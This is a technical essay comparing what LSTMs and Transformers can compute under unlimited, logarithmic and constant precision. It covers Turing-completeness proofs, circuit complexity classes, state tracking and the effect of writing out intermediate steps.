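Small errors are also a problem, because every pop multiplies them by 4. An error of $2^{-24}$ grows to 1/4 after eleven pops in a row, which is the width of the gap between a 0 on top and a 1 on top. The weights must be exact for the same reason.

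Siegelmann and Sontag restricted their weights to rational numbers because weights with endless arbitrary digits would let a network decide languages that no Turing machine can decide. As Yang explains in *Turing Machines and RNNs*, a few real numbers can encode an endless list of all the strings in any language, in order of length. A network that starts with this list on a second tape can decide whether a string belongs to the language by searching the list until it finds the string or reaches longer ones. Such weights have no physical counterpart, so the example mostly shows how much of a network's theoretical power can come from the digits of its weights.

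### Does the theorem cover the LSTM?

The 1992 theorem is the usual basis for calling LSTMs Turing-complete, but the network in it has no gates and differs from an LSTM in its timing and activation functions.

Siegelmann and Sontag's network first loads the whole input onto a stack, one bit per update, and then computes for as long as it needs. Korsky and Berwick (2019), in *On the Computational Power of RNNs*, object that recurrent networks in common use process tokens as they arrive. An LSTM that has to answer right after the last of $n$ tokens gets only $n$ updates, and unlimited precision would not make up for the missing time. In $n$ updates, the numbers in Siegelmann and Sontag's network grow to a length proportional to $n$, so an ordinary computer could reproduce the whole calculation in time polynomial in $n$. Many problems that a Turing machine can solve take more than polynomial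 time.

Korsky and Berwick therefore asked what a recurrent network can do without the extra time. They proved that, with unlimited precision, a network with one hidden layer and the ReLU activation, $\max(0, z)$, is at least as powerful as a pushdown automaton. This network also keeps a stack in the digits of a number. An opening bracket divides the number and a closing bracket multiplies it, so the network has one unit for each operation. A large negative weight switches off the unit that does not apply. They also proved the result for the gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is similar to the LSTM, but only with infinitely large weights and a special output function.

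The LSTM's activation functions cause a different problem, because $\sigma$ and $\tanh$ are smooth curves that never reach their limits. Even if two inputs are exactly 0 or 1, a smooth unit computes their logical AND only approximately, with an error that depends on the inputs. Those errors would carry over into the digits that hold the tape.

Kilian and Siegelmann (1993), in *On the power of sigmoid neural networks*, got around this for networks whose activation is a rescaled $\tanh$. They designed an "alarm clock machine", which stores a number as the delay between the alarms of two clocks. Between alarms, the control units are idle and settle back towards fixed resting values exponentially fast, which removes accumulated error before it can disrupt the computation. When an alarm goes off, the control units may delay a clock by one tick or lengthen its period.

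The construction is exponentially slow because it uses a machine that can only count, and a tape of 20 bits can require a count of about a million. Kilian and Siegelmann warn that nobody can fix the number of bits in advance, and that the construction is "exquisitely sensitive" to noise and rounding. They consider their theorem partly a negative result because it implies that no general method can predict whether such a network will ever settle down.

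Neither theorem includes gates. If the LSTM used clipped straight lines instead of its curves, the gates would not prevent the 1992 theorem from applying. Holding the forget gate at exactly 0 and the other two gates at exactly 1 would make $h_t$ a clipped weighted sum of $h_{t-1}$ and the input, which is the 1992 network up to a rescaling and a suitable starting state. But the sigmoid cannot reach exactly 0 with finite weights, so a trace of the old cell state always remains. These constructions are so sensitive that a separate proof is needed to show they still work with that trace. The 1992 theorem therefore covers an idealised LSTM with clipped lines, but not, by itself, the standard one.

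Another approach gives the network a separate memory instead of packing the tape into digits. In *A provably stable neural network Turing Machine*, Stogin, Mali and Giles (2020) attached a differentiable stack to a recurrent network. They proved that the stack stays close to an ideal one after any number of pushes and pops, and extended the design to a Turing machine. This keeps errors from accumulating, but the growing memory is outside the hidden state, so the result does not apply to a plain LSTM.

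### A Transformer that keeps a record

Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic first announced the corresponding proof for the Transformer in 2019 and gave it in *Attention is Turing Complete* (2021). Their Transformer's encoder holds the input, and its decoder produces one output vector for each step of the Turing machine. Each output vector contains the machine's current state, the symbol under the head and the direction of the last move. There are only finitely many combinations of these, so each output could be a token from a fixed vocabulary.

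No output contains the tape. But the outputs together determine everything the machine has done, and attention can search them. Chiang, Rawski and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers and Turing Machines*, illustrate this with a machine that checks whether the number of 1s in a string is a power of two. On the input 11, its first steps are as follows:

| Step | Head position | Last visit to this cell | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move |
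|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 1 (input) | blank | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | none | 1 (input) | x | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | none | blank | blank | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | step 1 | x | x | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | step 0 | blank | blank | +1 |
| 5 | 1 | step 3 | x | | |

The head position is the sum of all earlier moves. At step 5 it is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. The symbol in that cell is the one the machine wrote on its last visit, at step 3. If the machine has never visited a cell, the cell still holds its input symbol or a blank.

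The decoder of Pérez and colleagues carries out this reasoning in three layers.

The feed-forward network in the first layer computes the machine's transition by table lookup. It combines the state and the symbol into one vector with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, then multiplies this vector by a matrix whose rows list the machine's rules. The result is the next state, the symbol to write and the move.

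To track the head position, the second layer sets all queries and keys to zero, so every step so far gets the same score and attention returns the plain average of the head's moves. At step $i$, counting from 0, this average is $c_{i+1}/(i+1)$, where $c_{i+1}$ is the head's next position. Attention can't produce the sum because its weights always add up to 1, so the network uses this fraction instead.

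**The last visit.** The third layer has to find the most recent step $j$ at which the head was on cell $c_{i+1}$. Pérez and colleagues choose queries and keys whose dot product is

$$
\chi_j = \frac{1}{(i+1)(j+1)}\left(c_{i+1} - c_j + \frac{1}{3(i+1)(j+1)}\right),
$$

and use $-|\chi_j|$ as the score, so that the dot product closest to zero wins. For any step spent on the right cell, $c_{i+1} - c_j$ is zero and only the tiny last term remains. That term shrinks as $j$ grows, so the latest visit beats earlier ones. For step 5 in the table, the values of $|\chi_j|$ for steps 0 to 4 are about 0.213, 0.003, 0.065, 0.0008 and 0.041. Step 3 has the smallest, as it should.

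If the head hasn't visited the cell before, the smallest value belongs to the previous step. The head moves at every step, so it can't have been on the same cell then, and the network can treat this result as a signal that the cell is new. A final feed-forward network then selects the input symbol, a blank or the symbol found by attention, and the decoder produces the next output.

The construction needs one encoder layer and three decoder layers. Its vectors have $2|Q| + 4|\Sigma| + 11$ entries for a Turing machine with $|Q|$ states and $|\Sigma|$ symbols, so a machine with 7 states and 3 symbols requires 37 entries.

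### What the Transformer proof assumes

The Transformer's numbers still have to grow, but much more slowly. The positional encoding for position $n$ contains $n$, $1/n$ and $1/n^2$, and writing down a position up to $T$ takes about $\log_2 T$ bits. Pérez and colleagues conclude that precision proportional to $\log T$ is enough to simulate any Turing machine that runs for $T$ steps. For a million steps, a position takes 20 bits, and the products in the score take a few times as many. A recurrent network may need two million bits for the same run if the machine uses a new cell at every step. The Transformer spreads the information over many short numbers, as an actual key-value cache does, but it doesn't save memory overall because it keeps vectors for a million steps.

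Some growth in precision is unavoidable in this construction. Pérez and colleagues prove that, without positional encodings, their Transformer gives the same output for any two inputs with the same proportions of each symbol. (Their encoder has no causal mask, which would provide some information about order.) It can't distinguish aabb from aaabbb, for example, so it can't tell whether the number of a's is even. Fixed precision allows only finitely many different positional encodings, and adding those has the same effect as enlarging the alphabet. The same limitation therefore applies, and the Transformer is not Turing-complete. Later constructions use much lower precision and compensate in other ways, such as making the model larger as the context grows.

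The proof also replaces softmax with hard attention, which gives all the weight to the highest score and splits it equally if there is a tie. Pérez and colleagues describe this choice as fundamental to the proof. In the example above, a softmax over the five scores for step 5 would give each earlier step between 17% and 21% of the weight. The output would then blend the symbols written at all five steps, instead of being the symbol written at step 3.

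Multiplying the scores by a large constant sharpens the softmax, but the constant depends on the length of the run. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, note that in comparable constructions the gaps between scores shrink polynomially as the sequence gets longer, so the weights would have to grow polynomially. Turing-completeness requires a single set of weights that works for inputs of every length, and these constructions would not provide one. The only proof Brösamle and Eckstein know of for a softmax Transformer with fixed weights, by Jiang and colleagues (2026), needs exponentially many steps. It also needs numbers whose length is proportional to the machine's running time, which removes much of the Transformer's advantage in precision over the recurrent construction.

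Logarithmic precision is also less practical than it sounds. Brösamle and Eckstein report that rounding can break the earlier constructions at short context lengths, even with 32-bit numbers. So neither architecture, as people run it, meets the conditions under which it was proved Turing-complete.

### A Transformer that imitates a recurrent network

*On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling* contains a shorter proof, which shows that Transformers can simulate any recurrent network. Since recurrent networks are Turing-complete, Transformers must be too.

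The simulation needs one encoder layer, one decoder layer and one attention head. Each decoder output contains the recurrent network's full hidden state. At step $t$, attention uses the position to fetch the $t$-th input symbol from the encoder, and the decoder's feed-forward network applies the recurrent update to that symbol and the previous hidden state. After the input ends, attention keeps fetching an end marker, so the simulated network can continue computing until it halts.

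A variation on this proof covers Transformers with a causal mask and no positional encoding. Such a network can't look up a symbol by its position, so it tracks the fraction of the text so far that each symbol makes up. Suppose the input is a start marker followed by a and then b. The fraction of a's goes from 0 to 1/2 to 1/3, while the fraction of b's stays at 0 and then rises to 1/3. At every step, only the newest symbol's fraction rises, so the network can identify that symbol by comparing the fractions before and after the step.

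This proof makes little use of what distinguishes a Transformer from a recurrent network. It doesn't use the decoder's attention to its own earlier outputs, and the tape is again stored in the digits of the hidden state, at two bits per symbol if the simulated network is Siegelmann and Sontag's. The decoder must also pass a vector of unlimited precision from each step to the next, whereas a language model passes on a token from a finite vocabulary. Pérez and colleagues' construction is therefore a better guide to how a Transformer could carry out a long computation by generating text.

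The shorter proof helps identify which parts of a Transformer are essential for Turing-completeness. Pérez and colleagues had asked whether the residual connections, which add each block's input to its output, are necessary. *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling* reports that one type of residual connection is necessary.

### What "there exist weights" leaves out

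The table compares the assumptions, for a Turing machine that runs for $T$ steps on an input of length $n$.

| Proof | Architecture | Precision | Attention | Steps | Positional encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siegelmann and Sontag | Recurrent, clipped-linear | Unlimited, 2 bits per tape symbol | None | $4T$ plus a multiple of $n$ | None |
| Kilian and Siegelmann | Recurrent, sigmoid | Unlimited | None | Exponential in $T$ | None |
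| Pérez and colleagues | Transformer | Proportional to $\log T$ | Hard | $T$ | $n$, $1/n$, $1/n^2$ |
| *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling*, first proof | Transformer | Unlimited | Hard | Same as the simulated recurrent network | Position number |
| The same work, second proof | Transformer with causal mask | Unlimited | Hard | Same as the simulated recurrent network | None |

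All five results show that, for every Turing machine, some choice of weights makes the network simulate it. Researchers derived these weights by hand from the machine's table of rules, so the results establish expressivity but not learnability. Pérez and colleagues therefore see no contradiction between their theorem and the observation that trained Transformers struggle with inputs longer than those in training.

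The theorems also don't cover approximation. A language model that predicts the next word slightly better is more useful, even if its predictions are often wrong. Two architectures that can both simulate any Turing machine may still need very different numbers of weights, or amounts of data, to reach the same loss on ordinary text.

The assumptions of a proof also do not reliably indicate what would improve a trained model. Brösamle and Eckstein tested this by training small Transformers to imitate a search procedure for solving Sudoku puzzles, writing out every step. The models failed once the written record grew beyond a certain length. Proofs that rely on logarithmic precision suggest using longer numbers, but going from 16 to 32 bits had a negligible effect, while making the models larger helped. Brösamle and Eckstein caution that even their own, more realistic theorem overestimates what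 Transformers learn. It shows that Transformers can recognise every regular language up to a given length, but they are hard to train on such tasks.

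## What can each compute when its numbers have limited precision?

Networks used in practice store each number in 32 bits or fewer, and they normally have to answer as soon as they have read the input. Under these two limits, neither the LSTM nor the Transformer is Turing-complete, and theorists have worked out fairly exactly what each can still compute. The answer depends heavily on whether precision is constant or grows with the logarithm of the input length $n$, as in Pérez and colleagues' proof. All the results below assume a single pass over the input. Some of these limits don't apply to a Transformer that writes intermediate text before answering.

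### Recurrent networks as finite automata

If a recurrent network's hidden state consists of $m$ numbers of $p$ bits each, the state can take at most $2^{mp}$ values. Each new value depends only on the old one and the next symbol, so the network is a finite automaton, with those values as its states and the update rule as its transition function. This holds for any weights, and it includes LSTMs if $m$ counts the entries of both $h_t$ and $c_t$.

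Korsky and Berwick proved the converse as well: for every regular language, some simple recurrent network of finite precision recognises it. Their network has one ReLU unit for each pair of automaton state and input symbol. One way to wire it is to make the unit for state $q$ and symbol $a$ equal 1 when the automaton has just read $a$ and arrived in $q$:

$$
h_t[q,a] = \max\Big(0,\; x_t[a] + \sum_{(q',a')\,:\,\delta(q',a)=q} h_{t-1}[q',a'] \;-\; 1\Big),
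$$

where $x_t[a]$ is 1 if the current symbol is $a$ and 0 otherwise. Parity needs four such units. The unit for "odd, just read 1" switches on if the new symbol is 1 and either of the two "even" units was on before. The network that Delétang and colleagues trained on parity had four clusters of internal states, which correspond to the same four combinations.

An LSTM can imitate this kind of network too, because rounding lets its gates reach exactly 0 or 1, which they never do with unlimited precision. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) points out that $\sigma(x)$ cannot get arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 in finite arithmetic. For example, $\sigma(20)$ is about 0.999999998, which rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit floating point.

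Nowak and colleagues show that the rules for rounding and overflow can also change what a network computes, so "finite precision" alone does not fully describe a machine. They studied a type of linear RNN that multiplies each entry of its state by a number that is never negative. This RNN can count in repeating cycles of any even length if it uses unsigned integers, but in none of them if it uses floating-point numbers. It therefore cannot compute parity, the cycle of length two, in floating point.

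### Why the LSTM can count

Two networks with the same number of possible states may differ in how easily they can use them. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, compared the LSTM with the GRU, which many researchers regarded as nearly equivalent. The GRU updates its state by

$$
h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t .
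$$

Because $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1, each new entry is a weighted average of the old entry and a candidate between −1 and 1, so it always stays between −1 and 1. The LSTM has separate gates for keeping the old value and adding to it, so it can keep the whole value and add 1. It can also subtract 1 by setting the candidate to −1, leave the count unchanged by closing only the input gate, or reset it to zero by closing both gates.

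This makes the LSTM a kind of counter machine, which is a finite automaton with a few counters that it can raise, lower, reset and compare with zero. One counter is enough to recognise $a^n b^n$, the strings with some number of a's followed by equally many b's. The machine adds one for each a, subtracts one for each b, and accepts if the count ends at zero and no a came after a b. Two counters are enough to recognise $a^n b^n c^n$, which no pushdown automaton can do.

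A counter with a fixed number of bits also has a limit. A 16-bit floating-point counter that goes up by one gets stuck at 2,048, because 2,049 rounds back down, and a 32-bit one gets stuck at 16,777,216. An LSTM can therefore count without bound only if its precision grows with $\log n$, though few texts are long enough to reach the 32-bit limit. A GRU could in principle count by dividing the range from −1 to 1 into tiny steps, but its gates would have to hold exact intermediate values, whereas an LSTM's gates only have to be at the ends of their range.

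Weiss and colleagues trained one-layer networks of each type, with ten units, on strings with $n$ up to 100 for $a^n b^n$ and up to 50 for $a^n b^n c^n$. They then tested each network on 1,000 strings per language. For these strings, they chose $n$ at random, up to 200 for $a^n b^n$ and up to 150 for $a^n b^n c^n$, and made each block up to two symbols too short or too long. The test therefore included lengths both within and beyond the training range.

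| | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| $a^n b^n$, first errors | Above $n = 256$ | Accepts one b too many above $n = 38$ |
| $a^n b^n$, test accuracy | 100% | 87.0% |
| $a^n b^n c^n$, first errors | Above $n = 100$ | Accepts 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's |
| $a^n b^n c^n$, test accuracy | 98.6% | 86.9% |

Plots of the LSTM's cell state showed particular entries rising and falling steadily, like counters. The GRU's activations showed no such pattern, and the GRU made mistakes even at lengths it had trained on.

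The LSTM eventually failed because its gates were not fully open or closed. If it adds 0.99 for each a and subtracts 0.98 for each b, the count is off by half a unit after 50 pairs and by a whole unit after 100. Later work has not shown that trained LSTMs count reliably in general, and the ones Butoi and colleagues trained were imperfect on nearly all the non-regular languages they tested.

Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, made the difference between the GRU and the LSTM part of a general theory of saturated networks. A network is saturated by multiplying all its weights by a factor that grows without limit. Each sigmoid then outputs either 0 or 1, so the network can't rely on values in between. A saturated GRU is a finite automaton, while a saturated LSTM is a counter machine. Nowak and colleagues cite Merrill's work for the view that recurrent networks can only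 simulate finite automata, but the LSTM is an exception because it has counters.

Counters are much weaker than a stack. To recognise palindromes, a machine has to remember the whole first half of the string. Three counters that stay between −50 and 50 have about a million combinations of values, but there are about $10^{15}$ possible first halves of 50 bits. Weiss and colleagues therefore conclude that their counter machines cannot recognise palindromes, however many counters they have.

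### How one symbol's influence fades in a Transformer

The automaton argument does not apply to a Transformer, because a Transformer does not compress the text into a fixed-size hidden state. It is limited instead by attention, which takes averages. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2020) analyses the consequences.

Suppose the attention scores of a trained Transformer always lie between $-B$ and $B$, whatever the text. Then the weight on any one of $n$ tokens is at most

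$$
\frac{e^{B}}{n\,e^{-B}} = \frac{e^{2B}}{n}.
$$

For $B = 2$, no token can receive more than about $55/n$ of the weight, which is 0.55% in a text of 10,000 tokens. Changing one token therefore changes the head's output at other positions by an amount proportional to $1/n$. In the next layer's input, the vector at the altered token's position may have changed a lot, but the others have barely changed, and the layer averages them all with similarly small weights. With a fixed number of layers, the effect on the final output still shrinks like $1/n$, unless the network's answer is read from the altered token's position.

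Parity is the worst case for such a network. Flipping any bit reverses the correct answer but hardly changes the network's output on a long string. The network must therefore give "odd" and "even" nearly the same probability, and its loss approaches that of guessing as strings get longer.

Hahn proved that Transformers cannot recognise parity if they use hard attention that picks a single token. For softmax attention, Hahn showed that the difference between the two outputs becomes small, not that it disappears, assuming that scores stay bounded as texts get longer. This is compatible with the four-layer Transformer of Kozachinskiy and colleagues, which computes parity at every length. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) therefore overstates the softmax result when it summarises Hahn's work as showing that Transformers of constant depth cannot recognise parity.

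A small difference is lost when a number has too few digits to represent it. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly and returns the fraction of 1s in the input. With 2,048 ones among 4,096 bits, it should return 0.5. With 2,049 ones, it should return about 0.50024, but 16-bit floating point rounds this to 0.5 as well, so the head gives the same output for two strings of different parity. Telling apart all the fractions with denominator $n$ takes roughly $\log_2 n$ bits, which is why constant and logarithmic precision lead to different theories of the Transformer.

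### What is left at constant precision

Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, give an exact description for constant precision. Their Transformer uses softmax attention, has no positional encoding, and lets each token attend only to earlier ones. It recognises precisely the languages that a very small logic can define. A formula in this logic can state that the current symbol is, say, a. It can combine statements with "and" and "not". And it can state that something was true at an earlier position, written $\Diamond$. For example,

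$$
\Diamond\big(c \wedge \Diamond(b \wedge \Diamond a)\big),
$$

evaluated just past the end of a string, means that the string contains an a, later a b, and later still a c.

Softmax weights add up to 1, and a fixed-precision format has a smallest positive number, so only a limited number of tokens can have weights above zero. If the format could hold nothing between 0 and 0.001 and rounded down, a head that attended evenly to 1,001 tokens would give each a weight of 0. This seems to prevent the network from even checking whether a symbol occurred earlier, since a head that attended evenly to every occurrence of a common symbol would give them all a weight of 0.

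Li and Cotterell avoid this problem by using a second layer. Suppose attention can cover only one token at a time, and a statement $\psi$ is true at positions 1, 3 and 5.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\psi$ is true here | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head looks for an earlier $\psi$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $\psi$ is true here and the first head found one | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
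| Second head looks for an earlier 1 in the row above | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Either head found something | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head fails at positions 4 and 5 because two earlier tokens match. The second head searches only for tokens that both match and follow a match the first head could detect. There are never enough of these to make the second head fail, so the two heads together give the right answer at every position.

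The languages this logic can define are also the ones recognized by finite automata that never return to a state after leaving it. An automaton that looks for a, then b, then c only moves forward, but one that tracks parity goes from even to odd and back, so the logic cannot define parity. It cannot define bounded Dyck languages either, even with one type of bracket and no nesting, because every closing bracket returns the automaton to its start state. Recurrent networks of constant precision can recognize all of these languages.

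Li and Cotterell found that trained Transformers matched the theory. They generalised to longer strings with 100% accuracy on every language inside the predicted class, and did not generalise fully on any language outside it, whatever the learning rate or random seed. Rounding is probably not the direct cause of those failures. In 32-bit precision, attention weights spread over millions of tokens do not round to zero, and a Transformer has enough precision to count exactly on strings of moderate length. The results may reflect which solutions training finds, as Hahn and Rofin's work on parity suggests, as much as the limits of the arithmetic.

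### Transformers as shallow circuits

If precision grows with $\log n$, a Transformer can count, and theorists describe its limits with Boolean circuits. A circuit takes $n$ input bits and passes them through gates such as AND, OR and NOT. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures how long the computation takes if all gates work in parallel. Its size is the number of gates. The complexity classes below all allow size to grow polynomially with $n$, and they differ in depth and in the kinds of gates:

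- AC0 has constant depth, and its AND and OR gates can take any number of inputs.
- TC0 also has majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.
- NC1 allows depth proportional to $\log n$, but each gate takes only a few inputs.

AC0 lies inside TC0, and TC0 lies inside NC1 because a small tree of simple gates can replace each majority gate. The chain of inclusions in *LED* (2026) implies the second inclusion.

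With majority gates, a constant-depth circuit can compute parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd. Padding a majority gate with constant inputs turns it into a test for "at least $k$ ones". For four bits, the number of ones is odd if there is at least one but not at least two, or at least three but not at least four. The same pattern works for longer inputs, with more gates but no more depth, so parity is in TC0. A classical theorem of circuit complexity shows that parity is not in AC0, which has no majority gates.

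In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that everything a fixed-depth Transformer can compute in one pass with $O(\log n)$-bit numbers is in TC0. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains that the equivalent circuit has constant depth because the number of layers does not depend on input length. The survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, outlines the usual proof, which builds a small circuit for each operation in a layer and joins these circuits together. Averaging over $n$ tokens is the step that requires majority gates.

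At constant precision, the same method gives AC0. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) attributes this result to the case where rounding follows every arithmetic operation. In that case, no constant-precision Transformer can compute parity for every input length, with or without positional encodings.

These are upper limits, so a Transformer may not be able to solve every problem in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Transformers can compute everything in TC0 if the width of their vectors can grow polynomially with the length of the text. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* describes a conjecture that Transformers with vectors of constant width cannot solve some TC0 problems.

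### Following five objects

State tracking means following a system through a series of updates, such as swaps of cards on a table. Suppose five cards lie in the order ABCDE. Swapping the first two and then the second and third gives BCADE, but doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives CABDE. A network therefore can't work out where the cards are just by counting the swaps of each kind, whereas it can compute parity by counting the 1s, because their order doesn't matter.

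In theory, a recurrent network can do this. Five cards have 120 possible orders, so an automaton with 120 states can track their order through any number of swaps. If the only updates are the four swaps of neighbouring cards, the construction for finite automata described earlier needs 120 × 4 = 480 units, each holding a 0 or a 1.

A circuit of logarithmic depth can also solve the task. Two consecutive updates combine into one rearrangement, so the circuit can combine the updates in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand updates take ten rounds. The same method works for every finite automaton, since each symbol maps every state to a next state, and two such maps combine into one. All regular languages are therefore in NC1.

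Barrington (1989) proved that five objects are enough to make the task as hard as anything in NC1. The proof turns logic into shuffling. Let $\alpha$ and $\beta$ be the following rearrangements, in which the arrows say where the object at each place goes:

$$
\alpha: 1\to2\to3\to4\to5\to1, \qquad \beta: 1\to3\to5\to4\to2\to1 .
$$

A program can compute $P$ AND $Q$ by doing $\alpha$ if $P$ is true, doing $\beta$ if $Q$ is true, undoing $\alpha$ if $P$ is true, and undoing $\beta$ if $Q$ is true, in that order. If $P$ is false, only $\beta$ and its reversal remain, so they cancel. If $Q$ is false, $\alpha$ cancels in the same way. If both are true, the combined effect is $1\to3\to2\to5\to4\to1$, which moves every object. So the objects move exactly when $P$ AND $Q$ is true.

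This trick can be repeated by using four-step sequences as the steps of a larger sequence. Each level makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth $\log_2 n$ becomes a list of about $4^{\log_2 n} = n^2$ rearrangements, which is short enough for a polynomial-size circuit to output. With three or four objects, the trick stops working after a few levels because the order of the rearrangements it produces no longer affects the result.

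If TC0 circuits could follow five objects through any list of rearrangements, they could therefore evaluate every NC1 circuit, and the two classes would be equal. Most researchers believe the classes are different. If so, no Transformer with fixed depth and logarithmic precision can follow the objects through lists of every length in one pass, while an LSTM with constant precision can.

A Transformer with enough layers could, in principle, combine updates in pairs as the circuit does, so a deep one might handle a thousand updates correctly. The theorem shows only that any Transformer of fixed depth must fail at some length. Merrill and Sabharwal connect this weakness to the parallel computation that makes Transformers fast.

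### Has anyone proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1?

As of late November 2026, no published proof appears to have settled whether TC0 is smaller than NC1. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open the question of whether TC0 equals PTIME, the class of all problems solvable in polynomial time. A proof that TC0 is smaller than NC1 would have answered that question too, because NC1 lies between TC0 and PTIME.

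On November 24, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the claim that P ≠ NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the most important result of the year in his field, but he wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. TC0 and NC1 are traditional classes. The next day, Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) described several more breakthroughs, none of them about TC0 and NC1.

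One of those breakthroughs is a reason not to rely too heavily on expert opinion. Aaronson recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices, was exactly 2. OpenAI proved that it is 9/4.

If TC0 were equal to NC1, the circuit argument would no longer rule out five-object tracking at logarithmic precision. An ordinary Transformer might still be unable to do it, since a Transformer of constant width may not be able to compute everything in TC0. The results at constant precision would still hold, because they depend on proved limits of AC0 and on Li and Cotterell's exact characterisation.

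### An awkward ranking

The table shows what a network of fixed size can do on inputs of every length. The constant-precision column for the Transformer assumes Li and Cotterell's setting.

| Task | LSTM, constant precision | Transformer, constant precision | LSTM, logarithmic precision | Transformer, logarithmic precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Bounded Dyck languages | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
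| Following five objects | Yes | No | Yes | No, unless TC0 = NC1 |
| $a^n b^n$ | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In every row of the table, the LSTM does at least as well as the Transformer. Limited precision explains why neither is a universal computer in practice, but it favours the LSTM on state tracking. Whatever makes Transformers better at modelling language must therefore either outweigh this disadvantage or come from tasks other than state tracking.

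Hahn suggested that a model can approximate natural language well even if it is too weak for the formal languages linguists use to describe it. The next word in a sentence rarely depends on every earlier word the way parity depends on every bit. A model that fails on the rare text requiring hundreds of exact updates would still predict almost as well on average.

The choice of tasks also matters, because all four can be done with a small number of states or a single counter, which suits an LSTM. An LSTM with logarithmic precision cannot check palindromes, since its state has far too few possible values to record the first half of a long string. A constant-depth circuit can, by comparing the first symbol with the last, the second with the second-to-last, and so on, all at the same time. The TC0 limit therefore does not rule out a Transformer checking palindromes, and a Transformer's key-value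 cache has an entry for every symbol.

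## Does writing out intermediate steps change the comparison?

In theory, writing out intermediate steps favors the Transformer. When networks of limited precision must answer immediately after reading the input, the LSTM does at least as well as the Transformer at tracking five objects and similar tasks. The Transformer does better when both can first write a chain of thought (intermediate text they reread before answering).

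Writing out intermediate steps helps a Transformer in two ways. Within one pass, information moves only upwards through a fixed number of layers. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that a written token takes a result from the top layer back to the bottom, where the next pass can build on it. Each token also adds an entry to the key-value cache, so the model's memory grows as it works. For example, a model following five cards through a thousand swaps can write down the new order after each swap. Each step then needs only the last written order and the next swap, and attention can fetch both.

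A recurrent network also reads the text it generates, but that text can affect later steps only through the hidden state. Writing out intermediate steps therefore gives the network more time to compute, not more memory.

### What a given number of steps buys

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measured the benefit by the number of written steps $t(n)$ allowed for an input of length $n$. They proved that

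$$
\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n).
$$

Here $\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$ contains the problems that Transformers can solve with $t(n)$ written steps. TIME and SPACE contain those that a Turing machine can solve with a number of steps or tape cells proportional to the amount in brackets. The left side holds because each written token can record one step of a Turing machine, as in Pérez and colleagues' proof. The right side holds because a Turing machine can store the written tokens and recompute everything else in very little space. Three cases follow:

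- With a logarithmic number of steps, a Transformer can solve only problems that need logarithmic memory. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem for which so few steps help.
- With a linear number, it can recognise every regular language, so it can follow five objects. It cannot recognise every context-free language unless a roughly quadratic-time method exists. The fastest known methods are slower than that, taking about as long as multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices.
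- With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those that a Turing machine can solve in polynomial time.

The constructions use hard attention, a small change to the normalisation, and precision that grows with the logarithm of $n + t(n)$. They also have to match visits to the same tape cell, although attention gives the head's position only as a fraction, $c/i$ at step $i$, as in Pérez and colleagues' proof. Merrill and Sabharwal rescale the vector $(c/i,\ 1/i,\ -c/i,\ -1/i)$ to length 1, which cancels the $i$. For cells $q$ and $k$, the dot product of these vectors is

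$$
\frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}},
$$

which equals 1 only if $q = k$. The margin is thin, however. For cells 100 and 101 the result is about 0.999999995, which 32-bit floating point rounds to 1.

Brösamle and Eckstein avoid such thin margins by writing positions in binary, with one bit per vector entry. With bits coded as 1 and −1, the seven-bit codes for 100 and 101 have a dot product of 5, against 7 for an exact match. Ordinary softmax attention can separate these scores without enormous weights. Longer computations need a larger model, because simulating a Turing machine for up to $\hat{t}$ steps takes depth and width proportional to $\log \hat{t}$. However, the number of bits per activation grows even more slowly than $\log\log \hat{t}$. They argue that bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens.

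### Why the same steps do less for a recurrent network

Suppose a recurrent network's state has $B$ bits and the network always writes its most probable token. Once the input ends, the state determines the next token, and the two determine the next state. Within $2^B$ steps, the network must either answer or return to an earlier state and loop forever. Its answer depends only on its state at the end of the input, so it is still a finite automaton. This applies to LSTMs of constant precision, no matter how many intermediate tokens they write.

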